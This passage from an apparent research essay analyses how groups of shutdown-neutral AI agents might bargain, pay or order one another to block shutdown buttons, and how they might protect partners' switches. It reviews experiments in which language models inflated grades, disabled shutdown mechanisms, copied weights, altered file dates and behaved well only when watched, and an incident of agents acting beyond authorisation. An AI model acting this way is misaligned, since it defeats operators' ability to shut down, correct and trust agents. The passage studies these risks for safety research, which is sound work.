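John and David can trade because each has something the other wants. John gives way on mushroom in return for David giving way on anchovy. The ten agents have nothing to offer one another. Any contract would change the group's prospects in the same way for all of them, so either they would all gain from it or none would.

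The ten agents might still gain from a joint plan. If they face the same two swaps and follow the contract's rates, they all get L+ instead of L, with the same chance of S as before. But a single agent that controlled the server would want this plan for the same reason, so the group adds nothing to the argument about one agent. That argument still assumes that the agent can be pictured as a committee or can commit itself in advance.

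For agents with utility sets, one can see this by treating each agent's functions as separate parties. In all ten agents, the function that puts S at −2 would accept swaps from L to S if the function that puts S at 2 accepted swaps from S to L+. Neutral agents have no functions to bargain, and whether they adopt the plan depends on how much each swap uses up and whether they stick to plans they no longer like.

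One member with complete preferences makes less difference under the unanimity rule than under the two Pareto rules. If nine agents are neutral and the tenth always prefers late shutdown, each of the nine has a veto. Suppose the tenth proposes to block every shutdown, at a loss of half a paperclip at either length. The nine prefer to refuse. But if the tenth also promised to make more paperclips for them, and the promise was worth more than half a paperclip at every length, Neutrality would require them to accept, even though they don't resist shutdown for its own sake.

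Groups that can make contracts therefore need a stricter safeguard than a shared gap. Wentworth suggests that a single agent shouldn't cause switches between outcomes where people press the button and outcomes where they don't, even if the overall chance of each stays the same. Applied to a group, this rule would forbid any contract that makes the shutdown time depend on the members' bargain, but still let members trade vetoes over plans of the same length. If mushroom, pepperoni and anchovy stood for three late plans, John and David's contract would get more useful work out of the group without affecting when anyone could switch it off.

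## Groups of agents that can each be shut down

The ten agents on the server share one switch, so they all shut down together. But operators often want to stop one faulty agent and leave the rest working, which requires a separate switch for each agent. Neutral agents that would never fight over a shared switch may have good reason to block one another's separate switches.

### One button for the whole team

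Suppose ten neutral agents together face the earlier choice between Allow and Resist, where resisting leaves each agent with one fewer paperclip at both lengths. Every agent prefers to allow shutdown, so any group that follows the strict Pareto rule allows it, even if the group has a preference where its members have a gap.

A planner who adds up the agents' expected paperclips will favor resisting shutdown, because the team's expected total is 18 if it resists and 12 if it allows shutdown. If the planner adds up Neutrality+ scores instead, allowing shutdown scores 40 and resisting scores 20. A developer could easily choose the first method without noticing the danger, since expected output is a natural measure of a team's performance.

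Whether the agents agree also depends on which of them lose something by resisting. If they share a goal, a lost paperclip is a loss to all of them. If they have separate goals and one agent does all the resisting and bears all the loss, the other nine lose nothing at either length. They are therefore indifferent, and the strict Pareto rule doesn't apply. Under the unanimity rule, the group still allows shutdown, because all ten agents find allowing it at least as good as resisting and one finds it better. A majority vote among agents that express a preference gives the same result, by one vote to none.

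No agent gains by resisting alone either, because its teammates always stop when it does.

The drawback is that people have to stop all ten agents to stop one. If nine are doing useful work, people may put off pressing the button until they are sure something is wrong.

### A button for each agent

An example that follows directly from the definitions shows that separate shutdown buttons change the agents' incentives. Two neutral agents want the team to make as many paperclips as possible. Each makes one paperclip per step for up to two steps. People halt each agent after its first step with probability 0.9, independently of the other. Either agent can spend 0.2 of the team's paperclips at the first step to protect itself or its partner, which lowers the protected agent's probability of being halted to 0.1.

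In Thornley's examples, an agent's life ends at its own shutdown, so an agent that is shut down after one step counts only the paperclips made in that step. The table shows how one agent scores its options under Neutrality+, assuming that its partner protects nobody and that a paperclip counts the same at both lengths of life.

| | If it runs for one step | If it runs for two steps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
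| Protect nobody | 2.0 | 3.1 | 5.1 |
| Protect its partner | 1.8 | 3.7 | 5.5 |
| Protect itself | 1.8 | 2.9 | 4.7 |

Protecting itself only makes an agent's own long life more likely, so a neutral agent expects to lose 0.2 paperclips at each length of life. Given that the agent itself has a long life, protecting its partner raises the team's expected output from 3.1 paperclips to a net 3.7. Its partner reasons the same way, so each agent protects the other instead of itself.

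This protection cuts people's chance of halting both agents after the first step from 81 per cent to 1 per cent. Both agents have kept their preference gaps, and neither has used any resources for its own survival.

The motive is the same as in the earlier example, where a parent built a resisting subagent, but here no agent has to build anything. The fix described there, which counts every agent's shutdown time in the length of a life, would remove the motive here too.

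### When protection stops

If protection uses up c paperclips, the agent loses c at both lengths and gains 0.8 at one of them. It therefore protects its partner as long as

0.8 − 2c > 0,

which means as long as c is below 0.4. This is true whether or not its partner returns the favour. The next table compares the score that each agent gives to two outcomes: neither agent protects the other, or both do.

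| Cost of protection | Neither protects | Both protect | What each agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.1 | 5.5 | Protects the other |
| 0.2 | 5.1 | 5.1 | Protects the other |
| 0.3 | 5.1 | 4.7 | Protects the other |
| 0.5 | 5.1 | 3.9 | Leaves the other alone |

Between 0.2 and 0.4, the agents are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by protecting the other, whatever the other does, but both would do better if neither did. Each agent bears the burden of both acts of protection but gives no weight to the longer life that its partner's act makes likely. Both would therefore benefit from a binding contract not to protect each other, and that contract would make the team safer. Below 0.2, they would instead sign a contract to protect each other.

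The limit of 0.4 depends on several assumptions. If designers give long lives nine times the weight of short ones, the limit rises to 0.72. If the agents also care about paperclips made after their own shutdown, which POST permits, protection gains 0.8 in both long and short lives. The limit is then 0.8, and Neutrality alone requires protection below that limit.

In a larger team, one action can protect more agents. Suppose ten agents have separate switches that all run on the same software, and one agent can disable that software. The agent would give up as many as 3.6 paperclips to do so because it would protect its nine teammates. This would also disable the agent's own switch, although it would not have given up any paperclips to disable only that one.

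The limit falls if people tend to halt the agents together. Suppose an unprotected partner would still be running with probability 0.7 when the agent is. Protection then raises that probability only to 0.9, and the limit drops to 0.1. If people always halted both or neither, protecting the partner would gain nothing, as with a shared button.

### Learning from a partner's interruptions

In these examples, agents work out that protecting a partner benefits them. Agents can also learn to protect a partner during training, without any plan. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam sits in the front car and sometimes takes over to brake, while Bob sits in the car behind and never interferes.

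Both cars are rewarded for arriving quickly and penalized for driving too close to the car in front. Adam doesn't dare brake when Bob's car is right behind him, so Bob's car learns to follow closely, which brings a small penalty but avoids the delays. Adam can still take control of his own car, but he is now afraid to brake, even on a snowy road.

Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong had earlier shown how a single agent can learn without adapting to interruptions. El Mhamdi and colleagues point out that giving each car such an algorithm wouldn't solve the problem, because each car also learns from how the other behaves. They propose that what an agent learns from a given experience should not depend on how often people interrupt any member of the team.

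They prove that agents can meet this standard under realistic conditions if each agent can see all the others' actions. Agents that see only their own actions may fail, because they learn to respond to their partners' interrupted behaviour as if it were normal. The remedy is to signal every interruption and remove the affected experiences from the training data. POST training would need a similar precaution if developers trained agents in teams.

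### Mixed teams

A team may also include agents without preference gaps. Under the two Pareto rules, one such agent could determine the whole group's ranking. In practice, it doesn't need a favourable voting rule if it can pay its teammates or give them orders.

Suppose a neutral agent wants paperclips and its partner, an ordinary maximiser, wants staples. They have separate buttons, with the same chances of being halted as before. The neutral agent doesn't care about staples, so it won't protect its partner without getting something in return. But protection gains the maximiser 0.8 staples on average. If the maximiser can make a paperclip as easily as a staple, both agents benefit when it gives the neutral agent any amount between 0.2 and 0.8 paperclips in exchange for protection. The neutral agent then does better at both lengths, so Neutrality requires it to accept.

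The maximiser could also pay the neutral agent to block the neutral agent's own button, perhaps because it relies on that agent's work. If the maximiser pays before the first step ends, regardless of what happens next, any amount above 0.2 paperclips is enough. If it pays only when the neutral agent is still running at the second step, Neutrality+ requires more than 0.4, because the neutral agent receives the payment at only one length but bears the cost at both.

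The cheaper arrangement requires a way to check the neutral agent's work. Once that agent has been paid, it would rather break its promise, because blocking the button can only lose it paperclips. If the maximiser can't tell immediately whether the agent has blocked the button, it would have to pay based on results.

Giving orders may take even fewer resources. Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo note in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) that a growing share of language models' interactions are with other models, and that orchestrators now direct subagents. Among lives of the same length, a useful subagent usually prefers those in which it follows its instructions. Suppose it is ordered to block a button. If obeying is worth one paperclip to it and blocking the button uses up 0.2, it gains 0.8 at each length by obeying. Neutrality therefore requires it to block the button, even if the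 button is its own. To prevent this, designers would have to give the subagent an aversion to such orders that outweighs the value of obeying them.

Neutral agents also can't be relied on to keep a shared shutdown button working. If a maximiser blocks the button using its own resources, neutral teammates with other goals lose nothing and won't use any of their own resources to stop it. If they share its goal and the blocking uses up a paperclip, they will give up as much as one paperclip to prevent the loss. But they do this only to save the paperclip, so they won't intervene if the maximiser finds a way to block the button without using one up.

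Even an agent that isn't neutral might accept correction if it is unsure what the human wants. In the off-switch game, a 2017 model, a robot lets a human decide for this reason. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) extends the game to two agents, each of which can choose one of two actions or let the human choose for it.

In one of the paper's cases, the agents have the same goal but don't know which of two jobs each should take. Suppose they consider both assignments equally likely, and the human picks the best available outcome with some probability and the worst otherwise. If one agent lets the human choose, then with the paper's payoffs the other does best to do the same when that probability is above two-thirds. If the agents already know their jobs, they never do better by letting the human choose.

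Agents' behaviour is harder to predict when they are unsure whether their interests conflict. Dable-Heath and colleagues find conditions in which an agent becomes more willing to accept supervision as the human becomes less reliable. They also study a defender that should accept correction, paired with an adversary that need not. The defender's willingness to ask for help depends on what it believes about the game and about the human. So even under this uncertainty, whether an agent accepts correction can still depend on its partners.

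### Experiments on models that protect other models

Researchers have begun to test whether current language models try to prevent the shutdown of other models. Nobody trained these models to have preference gaps, so the results are evidence about the motive to protect other agents, but not about whether POST would strengthen or weaken it.

*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) describes the best-known experiment, by Yujin Potter, Dawn Song and colleagues at two University of California campuses. The researchers placed models in a fictional AI company and asked them to grade another model's work or to manage files that included its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Doing the job properly would lead to the other model's shutdown. The researchers did not tell the models to prevent the shutdown.

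All seven models sometimes tried to protect another model from shutdown. They inflated grades, changed settings to disable the shutdown mechanism, or copied the other model's weights to a different server. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the mechanism in 99.7 per cent of trials when it had previously worked well with the other model. Gemini 3 Pro copied the weights in up to 97 per cent of trials. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly objected openly, refusing the task and calling the shutdown unethical.

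*Peer preservation in LLMs* reports an independent replication with five of the models. Each partner had a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10 in records of past work, and in most scenarios models again did more to protect partners they had reason to trust. The exact rates are less certain. GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 came within 10 percentage points of the original figures, but Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. When the original team reran Gemini 3 Flash with the same set-up, its results also changed.

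The replication also found that, within the Qwen3.5 family, smaller models generally protected their partners more. More reasoning increased protection in Gemini 3 Flash but reduced it in GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5. In OLMo-3-7B, a small open model, the combined rate of the four kinds of misbehaviour stayed between about 15 and 18 per cent through three stages of training. Weight copying fell from 9.1 to 2.8 per cent, but behaving well only under observation rose from 0.7 to 5.0 per cent, so a developer who measured only weight copying would have thought that training was working.

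Other evidence is weaker. Researchers from Stuttgart and Oxford asked agents to supervise another system and switch it off if necessary. According to AOinform's *Искусственный интеллект выступил против отключения других ИИ-агентов* (2026), which relies on a report in the newspaper *Bild*, the agents tried to prevent the shutdown in 38.3 per cent of cases. i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (2026) reports that METR, which evaluates AI models, documented agents giving up their own chance of completing a task in order to benefit their group.

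In a real incident, OpenAI's internal agents set up an unauthorised message board, took unauthorised actions to help one another, and then broke into systems at the AI company Hugging Face. Cassel and colleagues say it is unclear whether concern for other agents drove this cooperation.

### Why the models do it

Perhaps the models misunderstood their instructions. Misunderstanding seems to explain much of the resistance that models have shown to their own shutdown. Thorstad reports that a Google DeepMind team eliminated this resistance in three leading models, in the maths experiment by Schlatter and colleagues, by telling them exactly how to shut themselves down. Explaining the reason for the shutdown also worked.

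Misunderstanding could explain some of the results on protecting other models. In one scenario, the model has to delete files from a server that is about to close, and an ordinary administrator might well make a backup first. But in another, the model is allowed to move only files updated since 2025, and the other model's weights date from 2024. Gemini 3 Pro changed the date on the file so that it would qualify, which is hard to explain as a misunderstanding. In 99 per cent of the cases where Kimi K2.5 misbehaved, it wrote in its reasoning that the action conflicted with its instructions and gave a justification.

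Another explanation, as in the paperclip example, is that an agent protects a partner because the partner's work serves its goals. This fits the stronger protection of trusted partners. But in several scenarios the partner's work gets a failing mark by design, and all seven models gave some protection even to partners with a bad record, so usefulness can't fully explain the protection.

The replication replaced the other model with a human employee who would lose their job after a low grade. Across four models, protection of humans and of AI systems did not differ significantly, so loyalty among AI systems looks less likely as an explanation. The result fits a suggestion by Potter's team that safety training may have taught the models too broad an idea of harm. The team's other possible explanations are role-playing, patterns copied from training data and a genuine motive to preserve others.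 Song told Kahn that the team doesn't know which is right.

Cassel and colleagues looked for such motives more widely, in five newer models and seven settings. The models often behaved as if they cared about one another's welfare. Claude Opus 4.8 did so most, and it helped more when helping meant giving up less. The researchers call this apparent regard, because an agent that helps another for its own ends may behave the same way. Designers could at least make use of a motive that weakens when helping means giving up more, as they could with the limit of 0.4 in the example.

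In one experiment, Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 31 per cent of trials on average when another model was present, and in 1 per cent when it was alone. Some models reasoned that their partners needed them. A neutral agent might protect its partner, but it would not give anything up to keep itself running for the partner's sake. Researchers could test for neutrality by repeating the experiment with models trained on DReST and making self-protection use up something the model values. If the partner's presence still led a model to protect itself, its training would not have made it neutral.
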